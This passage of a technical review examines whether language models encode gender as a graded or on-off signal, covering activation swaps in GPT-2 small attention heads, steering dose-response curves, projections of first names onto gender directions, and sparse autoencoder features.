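Comparisons at a single strength have a related problem. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the effect of the same intervention on models in chat and in agent tasks. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the agent setting seemed to amplify the effect at some strengths and weaken it at others. Pinto recommends comparing the midpoints of the chat and agent curves instead. For gender, the midpoint is the scale at which the two pronouns tie. Interpolating between the published values gives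 0.70 for "he" prompts and 1.37 for "she" prompts. Removing the offset changes these to 0.93 and 1.04.

### How the directions combine

The effects of swapping the masculine and feminine directions add up. From scale 1 to scale 2, swapping only the masculine directions on "he" prompts lowers the logit difference by 1.04, and swapping only the feminine directions on "she" prompts lowers it by 1.70. The sum, 2.74, matches the effect of swapping both sets. At scale 20, the total changes are −20.68 for the masculine directions and −30.43 for the feminine ones. The paper's summary lists these changes as −21.38 and −19.93, which don't match its before-and-after values.

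The sizes of the drops also fit the output gaps. The gaps of the two feminine directions in head 10.9 total 14.4 units, and those of the masculine directions in heads 9.7 and 11.8 total 8.6. Dividing the drops by these totals gives 0.12 logits per unit for both groups. This assumes that the swap changed exactly these four directions, which the paper's partial list suggests but doesn't confirm.

The curve flattens beyond scale 5. Each unit of scale lowers the logit difference by about 2.7 between scales 1 and 5, but by only 1.6 between scales 15 and 20. Layer normalization explains this, because it rescales the final vector to a standard size. If a push is at right angles to the original vector and equally long, the total is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original, so rescaling reduces the push's contribution to 71% of what it would otherwise be. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in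 *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as the push grows without limit, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the direction of the push but not on the prompt. The flattening is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 small's gender code has reached a maximum.

### Differences within a class

The swap shows that the difference between the two class means affects the pronoun. It doesn't show whether the model uses differences within a class, such as between a strongly feminine name and a weakly feminine one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much those differences matter on these prompts.

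The four activations have standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.04 within each class, roughly 5% of the distance between the class means. Moving the activations that whole distance changes the logit difference by about 2.7. If all four rise or fall together by one standard deviation, the logit difference should change by about 0.13. But the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.48 on "he" prompts and 2.12 on "she" prompts, so the within-class spread in the activations would explain less than 1% of its variance.

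The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The response is proportional over this small range.
- The rest of the variation in the logit difference is independent of the activations.
- Only the direct route to the logits counts. If the indirect routes double the effect, the share rises to about 3% on "he" prompts.
- The reported spreads describe the same prompts as the logit differences.

The last assumption is doubtful. At scale 10 on "he" prompts, the logit difference moves by 26.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.52, about a fifth of the average. Activations that vary by 5% can't cause such a wide spread on their own. Layer normalization could cause some of it, since the same change affects the logits more when the final vector is short.

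On a few "she" prompts, apparently six, the model's first choice had been "he". From scale 5 upwards, a third of these switched to "she", although the swap was supposed to push the model towards "he". This would happen if the activations on those prompts were already beyond the "he" mean, because the formula would then push them back towards "she". But just two prompts with an activation near −0.27 would raise the standard deviation of the "she" group on 10.9 SV0 from 0.04 to about 0.10. The reported spreads may therefore leave out the prompts whose names were hardest for the model to classify, which are the most useful ones for telling a graded code from a discrete one.

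The direct test is class-mean replacement, the last of the four tests described earlier. Ahmad and colleagues didn't run it, since they always used the other class's mean. Their scales also start at 1, so they didn't test values between 0 and 1, which would have covered the gap between the two groups. An ambiguous name should fall in that gap if the code is graded.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a similar test on image classifiers, which separates their internal values into magnitudes and phases or signs. Replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch of images kept accuracy near the original 78%, while destroying the phases made it collapse. The magnitudes did differ between images, but that information was hardly needed to choose a class. The equivalent test for a single gender direction is to keep which side of the midpoint an activation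 falls on and discard its distance from the midpoint.

### Changing activations earlier in the network

Most research on larger models uses steering vectors. A researcher subtracts the mean activation on one set of texts from the mean on a contrasting set, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds it to the residual stream, usually in a middle layer. Later layers process the change, so the dose-response curve depends on more of the network than it does in the GPT-2 small swap.

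Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied how the strength of a change to the activation affects a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the internal vector. As the strength grows, every logit changes linearly, but the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. An S-shaped curve therefore doesn't rule out a graded code. The team also found mostly S-shaped curves in eleven real models, for concepts such as joy and evil.

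As the activation is pushed further towards a concept, the probabilities of most single words rise, peak and then fall, as the words most strongly tied to the concept take over. Pushing towards feminine could make "she" more likely than "he", but a stronger push could then make "herself" more likely than "she". The logit difference between "she" and "he" would not show this second change. The push also makes the model worse at predicting text in general. This harm grows with the square of the push's strength when the push is small, and levels off when it is very large.

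Effects on behaviour often stop growing much sooner. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a personality trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three kinds of curve in a single model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily and then dropped sharply. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the usual behaviour. A probe's accuracy in reading a trait from the activations didn't predict the shape of that trait's curve.

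The average can also hide failures on single prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering raised the logit of the intended answer on average, but on about a third of the test prompts it moved the logit difference the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked better when the individual differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were far apart along the steering direction. Braun measured this separation as

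$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means and $s_+$ and $s_-$ the standard deviations. For 10.9 SV0, the published figures give a $d'$ of about 23, so it is unsurprising that strong swaps flip nearly every prompt, whether the code is graded or discrete.

Changing a model's activations can make it favor words of the other gender while leaving much of the original gender information in place. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the final internal vectors of Llama-2-7B and checked whether words of the target gender became more likely than words of the original one. This succeeded in 81.4% of cases when the vectors were shifted to match the other gender's mean, and in 92.6% when a steering vector was added. New probes could still recover the original gender from 93.8% of the mean-shifted vectors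 and 99.3% of the steered ones, compared with 78.1% before the change. The model's preference between gendered words therefore depended on only part of the gender information in these vectors.

The effect of steering also depends on where in the network it is applied. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies models that score how well a document matches a search query. The researchers used documents that differed only in gendered words, and steered with strengths from −5 to 5. When they steered the late attention heads, positive strengths favoured the female version and negative strengths favoured the male version. When they steered the word embeddings at the input, the difference between the versions shrank towards zero in both directions. They can't tell whether steering the embeddings neutralizes gender or just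 adds noise. The late heads also respond to words the document shares with the query, so steering them may have affected more than gender.

Later layers can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers moved the internal vector just after the first layer step by step from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes models as resisting small disturbances, more in some directions than in others. The resistance is stronger when more layers lie between the disturbance and the point of measurement. In that study, the researchers left out the last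 residual stream layer, where Ahmad and colleagues made their change, because it behaves atypically.

Repeating the swap at head 6.0, in the middle of GPT-2 small, would let MLP 7 and the late heads respond to it, but the swap could also activate units that stay silent on natural inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small circuit in which adding the difference between two class means flips the decision by activating such a unit. Moving the altered vector back into the range of natural ones removes the flip. A swap at the final residual stream avoids this problem because no hidden units follow it. At head 6.0, using scales between 0 and 1 would reduce the risk, and using activations from real prompts with ambiguous names would reduce it further.

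## Names, occupations and nouns that vary in degree of gender

The published results for GPT-2 small do not include an activation for an ambiguous name such as "Robin". Several research groups have tested larger models on such names and on occupations more associated with one gender. They measured whole hidden states, so their results show what gender information reaches a word's position but not which heads carry it there or in what form.

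### Estimating a gender direction from word pairs

The usual way to find a gender direction comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which used word embeddings trained on Google News articles. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a rough direction, but the words in a pair can also differ in other ways. "Grandfather", for example, is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs:

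1. For each pair, subtract the midpoint of the two word vectors from each of them. This leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the words.
2. Pool these vectors from all the pairs.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the pooled vectors vary most.

Suppose the differences, scaled to length 1, are (1, 0) for "she" minus "he" and (0.8, 0.6) for "woman" minus "man". The first principal component is then (0.95, 0.32), halfway between them, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. Projecting any other word's vector onto this direction gives the word's position on the gender axis.

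On the direction found by subtracting the "he" vector from the "she" vector, the occupations nearest the "she" end were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those nearest the "he" end were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The occupations' positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical they were. Each rating was the number of workers, out of ten, who judged the occupation to be stereotypical, so a graded score could come from ten yes-or-no answers.

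This method, like others that subtract one gender from the other, always gives a two-ended axis, and zero on that axis isn't necessarily neutral. In the Google News embeddings, both "female" and "male" fell on the feminine side of zero, with "female" further out.

### 470 first names in four models

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used nine of the ten word pairs, leaving out "Mary" and "John" so that no first name would shape the direction. Because a word's vector in a language model depends on its context, they averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. Half of these already contained the word, and the other half contained its partner, which they replaced with the word. The first component explained between 32% and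 42% of the variance, depending on the model.

They then chose 470 first names and sorted them into ten groups by the percentage of people with each name who are female in US Social Security records, from 0–2% to 98–100%. They put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences, averaged each name's vectors and projected the average onto the gender direction.

To check the direction, they trained a classifier to predict whether most people with a name are female. In Llama-3.1-8B it was right 75.5% of the time with the full vector and 75.2% with the projection alone, compared with 47% for a projection onto a random direction. The projection is a single number, so it kept nearly all the gender information that the classifier could extract from the thousands of numbers in the full vector. The accuracy is modest, though, since always answering "female" would be right for 54% of the names. Only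 11% of the names have a female share between 25% and 75%, so the classifier must have misjudged some names that are clearly gendered in the population.

An and colleagues next compared three quantities for each name: its female share, its projection, and the model's answer about its gender. They measured the answer by asking the model "Is [name] male or female?" and taking the probability of "female" relative to "male". The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the correlations between these quantities.

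| Model | Accuracy, full vector | Accuracy, projection | Share and projection | Share and stated gender | Projection and stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The models' answers closely follow the female share in the population, but that share accounts for only 16% to 46% of the variance in the projections.

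The projection and the answer both follow the female share, which is enough to make them correlate, so the last column doesn't show that the models use the projection to answer the question. With the share held constant, the published figures imply a correlation between projection and answer of 0.09 in Llama, 0.15 in Mistral, 0.17 in OLMo and 0.24 in Phi. Among names with the same female share, the answer "female" is hardly more likely when the projection is higher. The models may still use the direction, since the averaged projection could be a noisy measure of a signal that does affect the answer.

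### Could an on-off code give the same correlations?

Graded and on-off codes both predict a positive correlation between female share and projection. If a model gave every name above 50% female one projection and every name below 50% another, the correlation would be about 0.92 with An and colleagues' distribution of names. A perfectly graded code would give a correlation of nearly 1. Noise has lowered the correlations in the four models to between 0.40 and 0.68, so they can't distinguish the two codes.

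Because most names are strongly gendered, An and colleagues stretched ten unequal groups of female share into ten equal ones, so that 0–2% became 0–10%, 2–5% became 10–20%, and so on. This also turns the shares into something close to log-odds. The midpoints of the groups have log-odds of −4.6, −3.3, −2.5, −1.6 and −0.5 on the male side, and the same values with positive signs on the female side, so each step is roughly 1. A straight line on this scale would therefore support a code proportional to log-odds, the form required for a signal that feeds directly into the logits. It would not show that the projection is proportional to the female share.

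Averaging over 240 sentences could also hide an on-off signal, as in the second of the four tests described earlier. The sentences came from Wikipedia passages that originally used one of 24 names, half female and half male. Words such as "his" or "actress" earlier in a sentence might switch the signal for "Robin" on in some sentences and off in others, so the average would fall in the middle.

The spread of the signal across sentences for each name would show whether the signal is graded or either on or off. If it were 0.8 when on and 0 when off, a name for which it was on in half the sentences would have a standard deviation of 0.40, and a name for which it was on in 95% of them would have one of 0.17. If the signal were graded, there would be no reason to expect ambiguous names to vary more than others. The experiment produced 240 vectors per name, but An and colleagues report only results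 based on the averages.

Ambiguous names also differ from other names in ways unrelated to gender. An and colleagues note that language models treat names differently depending on how common they are, how many tokens they contain and whether a famous person has them. A model may put a rare name near the middle of the axis because it has learned little about the name, whereas a middle position for "Robin" could reflect evidence for both genders.

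Ethnicity is another confound in this sample. Of the 67 Hispanic names, 60 are in the two most extreme groups and none has a share between 25% and 75%. Asian names make up 19% of the whole sample but 35% of the names in that middle range. A comparison of ambiguous and clear-cut names is therefore partly a comparison of Asian and Hispanic names.

### Adding an occupation

An and colleagues also tested names in prompts such as "[Name] is a nurse. Is [name] male or female?", with 28 occupations. In the biographies they used, 90.9% of nurses and 21.1% of comedians are women. They projected the name's vector at its first mention, before the occupation, and at its second, after it. Within each group of names, stereotypically feminine occupations moved the second projection towards the feminine end, and stereotypically masculine ones moved it the other way. The probability of "female" rose with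 the feminine occupations and fell with the masculine ones.

Attention heads must have carried the effect of "nurse" to the second mention, but they could have copied the occupation itself rather than written a separate gender signal. The vector for "nurse" may already lie towards one end of the gender axis.

Except in OLMo-7B, the occupation changed the answer less for strongly gendered names than for ambiguous ones. A graded code would produce this pattern if the effects of the name and the occupation add up in log-odds. For example, if "nurse" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "female", a name at 50% rises to 82%, while a name at 99% rises only to 99.8%. But an on-off code would also produce the pattern if a weak clue could flip only ambiguous names. Comparing shifts in the logits would help distinguish the two explanations.

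### From hidden states to behaviour

An and colleagues then tested whether the projection predicts biased behaviour. They inserted each of the 470 names into biographies that had no names or pronouns and asked each model for the person's occupation, using about 3.6 million prompts per model. For one pastor's biography, Llama-3.1-8B output "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, which are 0.5%, 7% and 44% female, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete, all at least 99% female.

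For each occupation, An and colleagues measured the correlation between a name's femininity and the model's accuracy, and between the name's projection and the probability of the right answer. In Llama, these correlations were −0.55 and −0.65 for pastors, but 0.66 and 0.12 for nurses. For accountants, the projection appeared to matter (−0.42), although accuracy hardly depended on the name (−0.10). Across the 28 occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. They conclude that the projection is not yet a reliable way to detect bias. They didn't change any activations, so they can't say whether the projection causes the behaviour.

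A model can encode the gender of a name without the gender affecting its output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested prompts signed with men's or women's names. A probe recovered the gender of the name with at most 0.72 accuracy, and the name had no effect on the output. Probes recovered gendered writing style with about 0.98 accuracy, and style did affect the output. In *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, interventions on GPT-2 with a linear probe suggest that the model's estimate of an author's gender influences what it writes.

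Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, came closer to testing whether models use the degree of gender. They asked eight chat and instruction models to name the gender in a sentence, and scored each prompt $x$ by

$$s_x = P_x(\text{female words}) - P_x(\text{male words})$$

The researchers computed the gender direction from these scores, weighting prompts with stronger scores more heavily and measuring everything from the average of the neutral prompts. On new prompts, the correlation between the projection and the score was between 0.85 and 0.98. High correlations are partly expected, because the direction comes from the same kind of score and the researchers measured it just before the model named a gender. In most models, the scores also clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and three clusters alone can produce a high correlation.

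They then changed each hidden state in proportion to its own projection:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $v$ is the gender direction, with length 1. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 removes the projection. This cut the typical size of the score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the correlation was 0.98 in both. An equally good correlation can therefore go with very different causal effects.

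Setting $\lambda$ to −2 reverses the sign of each projection and keeps its size. When Cyberey and colleagues did this in Qwen-1.8B on sentences with a missing pronoun, the plot of pronoun preferences against projections became a mirror image of the original. The intervention changed each prompt in proportion to its projection, so this is some evidence that the model uses the projection's size as well as its sign. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported how well the projections predict preferences among prompts that lean toward the same gender. The result also depended on moving the zero point first, because most of the sentences lay on the feminine side, including many for which the model preferred "he".

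### Neutral as a midpoint or a separate category

Cyberey and colleagues asked the same model what a named person does for work, using 100 feminine, 100 masculine and 100 gender-neutral names. Projections were positive for feminine names and negative for masculine names, and tended to be closest to zero for neutral names. If the code were feminine-marked, the neutral names should have been near the masculine ones. The result favours a two-ended axis in the hidden states of Qwen-1.8B, although names the model knows little about could also fall near zero.

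Neutral words can also have their own representation. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond preferentially to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. Most are in the first three layers, and Llama 3.1 has a small additional group of neutral neurons in later layers.

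The method assigns each neuron to the category for which it is most distinctive. A neuron with an activation of 1 on feminine, 0.5 on neutral and 0 on masculine sentences would count as feminine, so the method can't identify neurons that represent gender as a scale. A neuron that responds most to neutral sentences doesn't fit a single linear scale with neutral in the middle. The neutral sentences contain words such as "they", so these neurons may respond to particular words rather than to the absence of a stated gender.

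Behavioural tests also use categories. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) tests whether models can infer from a pronoun that a person is male, female or non-binary, and pairs each pronoun with masculine, feminine and neutral names. In one example, a model chose "male" for a person called Alex although the sentence used the pronoun "xe". *ProText* (2026) reports that models sometimes wrote "they" or "individual" when the text didn't state a person's gender. Such an answer could come from an activation in the middle of a gender axis or from a separate neutral feature.

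### Grammatical gender, a category without degrees

In Spanish and French, even nouns for objects have a grammatical gender, which does not vary in degree. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated directions for grammatical gender from about 6,000 nouns in each language, using four BERT-style models.

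Xiao and Li compared three ways of finding the direction for grammatical gender. The simplest subtracts the average vector of one gender from that of the other. The other two train a classifier, either a support vector machine or linear discriminant analysis, to separate the genders. Xiao and Li then removed the direction from the vectors and measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns disappeared, and how much of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" remained. Removing a good grammatical direction should close the first gap but leave most of the second, because words for people also carry information about social gender.

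| Method | Gap between nouns removed | Gap between occupations kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 93% | 82% | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 80% | 0.77 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% | 0.58 |

Xiao and Li conclude that grammatical gender is better described as a shift between two overlapping groups than as a sharp boundary. A property with only two values can therefore appear in the hidden states as two broad distributions.

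Xiao and Li attribute part of the spread to what they call semantic contamination. Spanish writers associate the moon with softness and the sun with strength, and nouns also pick up associations from the topics around them. To reduce this, Xiao and Li put each noun into ten neutral templates as well as natural sentences. The templates removed more of the gap between nouns in all six combinations of language and model, but gave a better combined score in only three.

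A spread of names along a gender direction isn't enough to show that the model represents degrees of gender. Grammatically feminine nouns could serve as a control. If names that are all at least 98% female spread no more widely than these nouns do, the names' spread may reflect context and topic instead of differences in femininity. Xiao and Li report the gaps between groups but not the spread within each group, so their results don't provide this baseline.

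### The same design on single heads

No published study appears to have recorded the activations of individual attention heads on names that range gradually from male to female. The closest studies compare categories. Chen and colleagues found that the same few late heads in a search model accounted for the score differences in all three of their gender comparisons, and that only the size of the effect varied. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measured attention in individual heads of translation models and found that feminine pronouns drew more attention than masculine ones. Both studies used explicit words as gender cues, so they can't show how a head responds to a weak cue.

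GPT-2 small would suit the experiment because the gender directions of its heads are already known. A researcher could put names into "So [name] is a really great friend, isn't" and record each name's activation on 10.9 SV0, the strongest gender direction in head 10.9. If the two activation clusters of −0.273 and 0.652 stand for names that are 1% and 99% female, a graded code proportional to log-odds predicts about 0.19 for a 50% name, 0.27 for a 70% name and 0.41 for a 90% name. An on-off code predicts that each name's activation will be close to one of the two clusters. Under the graded code, the 70% name would be about nine standard deviations from the nearer cluster, so a few dozen names could distinguish the two codes.

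In a graded feminine-marked code, the activation would stay near −0.27 for every mostly male name and rise only as names became more feminine. The researcher would have to keep the names' frequency, fame, length and ethnicity roughly constant.

Recording heads 4.3 and 6.0 at the word "is" in the same runs would help show whether a graded signal becomes discrete before it reaches head 10.9. To test whether the model uses the degree of gender, the researcher could then swap activations between names, as in the stricter version of the fourth test.

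## Sparse dictionaries with continuous and on-off activations

Singular value decomposition gives each head of GPT-2 small at most 65 directions, all at right angles to one another, and the activation along each can be positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of directions, which need not be at right angles, but most versions allow only zero or positive activations. The two methods give different descriptions of gender in the same heads, partly because of the methods themselves.

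### How a sparse autoencoder describes an attention layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the internal vectors of a finished model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for the attention heads of each layer in GPT-2 small.

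Before a head writes to the residual stream, it holds its attention-weighted mix as 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues joined the mixes of a layer's 12 heads into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder computes an activation for each feature $i$ and then rebuilds the vector:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i), \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction that the feature reads, $d_i$ is the direction of length 1 that it adds back, and $c_i$ and $b$ are constants. Training adjusts all four to minimize

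$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term penalizes every activation, so the network leaves most of them at zero. In layer 10, about 16 of the 24,576 features are active at a typical word. Setting the layer's attention output to zero makes GPT-2 small worse at predicting text, and using the rebuilt vector instead avoids 85% of that decline.

A feature can draw on several heads. To measure each head's share, Kissane and colleagues cut $d_i$ into 12 pieces, one per head, and divided the length of each piece by the sum of the 12 lengths. An even split would give every head 0.083.

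### Why non-negative activations split an axis in two

Suppose that a layer represents gender as one axis along a direction $g$, with "Mary" at +0.8, "Robin" at +0.4 and "David" at −0.8. An autoencoder with non-negative activations can write $0.8\,g$ but not $-0.8\,g$, so it needs another feature that points the opposite way:

| | "Mary" | "Robin" | "David" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the axis | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
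| Activation of the "she" feature | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Activation of the "he" feature | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Separate "he" and "she" features in such a dictionary are therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two pronouns separately. Singular value decomposition can create the opposite problem by combining two separate features into their sum and difference.

The autoencoder could keep a single feature if the constant $b$ put the resting point at the masculine end. The activation would then be 0 for "David", 1.2 for "Robin" and 1.6 for "Mary", which would look like a feminine-marked code. But most words have no gender, and each of them would need an activation of 0.8, so the total penalty would be high.

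In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed that the usual activation functions follow from a sparsity penalty and a requirement that activations not be negative. ReLU subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations at each word. Dropping the requirement gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values.

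All of these functions can erase a weak gender cue, as can the nonlinear decoders of toy models. TopK keeps a weak activation only if fewer than $k$ other features are stronger, so whether "Robin" activates a gender feature can depend on what else the sentence is about.

Zhu and colleagues trained signed dictionaries on four models, including GPT-2 small. They compared sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman" and found a single feature with positive activations for "man" and negative ones for "woman". The dictionary could have used two one-sided features instead, so this result favours a single axis with two ends. However, merging two roughly opposite features frees a place in the dictionary, so training encourages the merger even if the model represents them separately. The dictionaries were also trained on the residual stream, not the output of attention heads.

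It is unclear whether signed dictionaries describe models better in general. Zhu and colleagues report that signed dictionaries have lower reconstruction error than TopK at most levels of sparsity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the reverse for a language model and a vision model, although the signed dictionaries were more stable.

### Gender features in GPT-2 small's attention dictionaries

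Kissane and colleagues ran "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" through their layer 10 dictionary and picked feature 14709 as the most important. Holding the attention weights fixed, they traced its activation back to earlier words. The word "is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11, while the marker at the start of the text contributed −0.27. This fits the 2023 circuit, in which the late heads read gender from "is".

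Neuronpedia, a website that publishes statistics on dictionary features, lists the words whose scores each feature raises and lowers most. Feature 14709 raises the scores of "his", "himself" and "he", and head 10.9 accounts for the largest share of it. The table lists five other pronoun features from layers 9 and 10.

| Layer and feature | Raises most | Lowers most | Largest head shares | Active on |
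|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14709 | his, himself, he | Unrelated symbols | 10.9 (0.36) | 3.475% of tokens |
| 10, 21569 | his, himself, he | they | 10.9 (0.39) | 1.112% |
| 9, 9938 | his, he, him | Unrelated fragments | 9.7 (0.28) | 1.267% |
| 9, 19621 | her, herself, she | Unrelated fragments | 9.7 (0.34) | 0.165% |
| 9, 11052 | she, her, hers | Unrelated words | 9.4 (0.29), 9.7 (0.17) | 0.698% |
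| 9, 14189 | his, him, he | her, she | 9.5 (0.27), 9.7 (0.12) | 0.003% |

Head 9.7 has the largest share in both a "his" feature and a "her" feature. Singular value decomposition gave the same head one direction, 9.7 SV1, whose activation is positive on "he" prompts and negative on "she" prompts. The dictionary's activations cannot be negative, which is enough to explain why it has two features where singular value decomposition has one direction.

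They don't explain why the two features aren't opposites. If 9938 and 19621 were the halves of one axis, each would lower the words that the other raises. According to Neuronpedia, feature 9938 raises "his" by about 6.4 per unit of activation, but the ten words it lowers most are unrelated fragments. The tenth falls by 1.96, so "her" can't fall by more than that. The words that Neuronpedia lists as most lowered by the "her" feature are also unrelated to "his".

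A gender axis could still produce this pattern if the head also writes a general pronoun signal. Suppose the pronoun signal raises both "he" and "she" by 3, and the masculine end of the axis raises "he" by 2.5 and lowers "she" by 2.5. A feature that combines the two raises "he" by 5.5 and "she" by 0.5. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because it is smaller for one active feature than for two. In this group, only the rare feature 14189 strongly lowers the other gender's pronouns (+5.0 for "him" and −3.4 for "her" on Neuronpedia). According to Neuronpedia, the second "his" feature of head 10.9 lowers "they" instead, so it may contrast singular with plural.

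The dictionaries provide some evidence against a purely feminine-marked code in heads 9.7 and 10.9. Such a code would have no "he" features, but the dictionaries contain "he" features that are active more often than the "she" features, though this partly reflects how often ordinary text mentions men. There could also be a default bias toward "he" in the constant $b$. Although the highest-scoring words for 10.9 SV0 are all feminine, the result for "Dave" suggests that head 10.9 writes something that raises "he" for a man, in addition to not raising "she".

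Automatic labels are unreliable for finding these features. Another language model wrote the labels after seeing examples of text that activates each feature. It described the "her" feature 19621 as mentions of political candidates, and Neuronpedia labels the "she" feature 11052 "punctuation and sentence structures". A layer 5 feature labelled "phrases about gender and authority" raises words such as "DragonMagazine" and "Brave", according to Neuronpedia. The label "gender dynamics" does fit layer 9 feature 3370, which raises "males" by 7.46 and "females" by 7.42, according to Neuronpedia. This feature represents gender as a topic and can't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

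The dictionaries are also least reliable in the late layers. On the indirect-object task, using the rebuilt vectors in layers 7 to 11 noticeably disrupted the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these layers contain many features for individual names, each too rare for the autoencoder to learn. A test of whether gender representations are graded would need such names.

### The "man" and "woman" experiment in Gemma-2-2B

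*Micro-experiment* also used one-sided dictionary features. It compared the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young" using attribution graphs, which show how much each feature contributes to the model's next word on one prompt. Gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" and 28.8% of the activation behind "man".

These percentages count only features that added at least 1.0 to the activation of the output, and they leave out any computation the dictionaries failed to capture. The experimenter also reports that gender features contributed 2.4 times as much in total to "woman" as to "man". If both measures cover the same features, the total activation for the two words was nearly equal, and features unrelated to gender, such as those for "young" and for people in general, contributed about 2.9 times as much to "man" as to "woman". This fits a masculine default,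 like the one in the translation models.

The steering results, in which only the female features could switch the gender of the output, are harder to interpret. The experimenter used multipliers of −0.1 for the female features and −0.5 or −1 for the male ones, but dictionary activations are never negative on ordinary text, so these values would not occur there. Steering the male features by +0.5 led the model to describe John as "a young, energetic cat". The experiment didn't reduce the female features from full strength to zero in small steps, which would show whether the output depends on how active they are.

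*Micro-experiment* also rests on one pair of prompts and on a measure that its author says may not be the best. Quick checks suggested a male default in German and French and a female default in Spanish, but commenters pointed out that the German prompt revealed the gender, since "junger" is a masculine form. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed and describe features computed by the MLPs, so they don't show what any head writes.

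### What weak activations contain

If we read dictionary features as graded, we take a weak activation of a "she" feature to mean weakly feminine, but the feature could be responding to something else. Kissane and colleagues checked a feature that predicts "board" when an earlier phrase containing "board" is repeating. Its strong activations nearly always matched that description, but some weak ones did not.

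Quirke and colleagues describe a clearer case in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. One feature responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to a wide range of text unrelated to code below that. They worried that the exact strength of each activation carried hidden, uninterpretable information, and tried to prevent this by making activations either on or off.

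Their binary dictionaries work in two steps. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations, and then every positive activation becomes 1. A feature therefore adds either its whole direction or nothing:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\left[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})\right] + b_{dec}$$

The step to 0 or 1 has no useful slope, so training used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of the experiments used skip-transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and include a linear shortcut, $W_{skip}\,x$. That shortcut can carry graded information past the on-off features.

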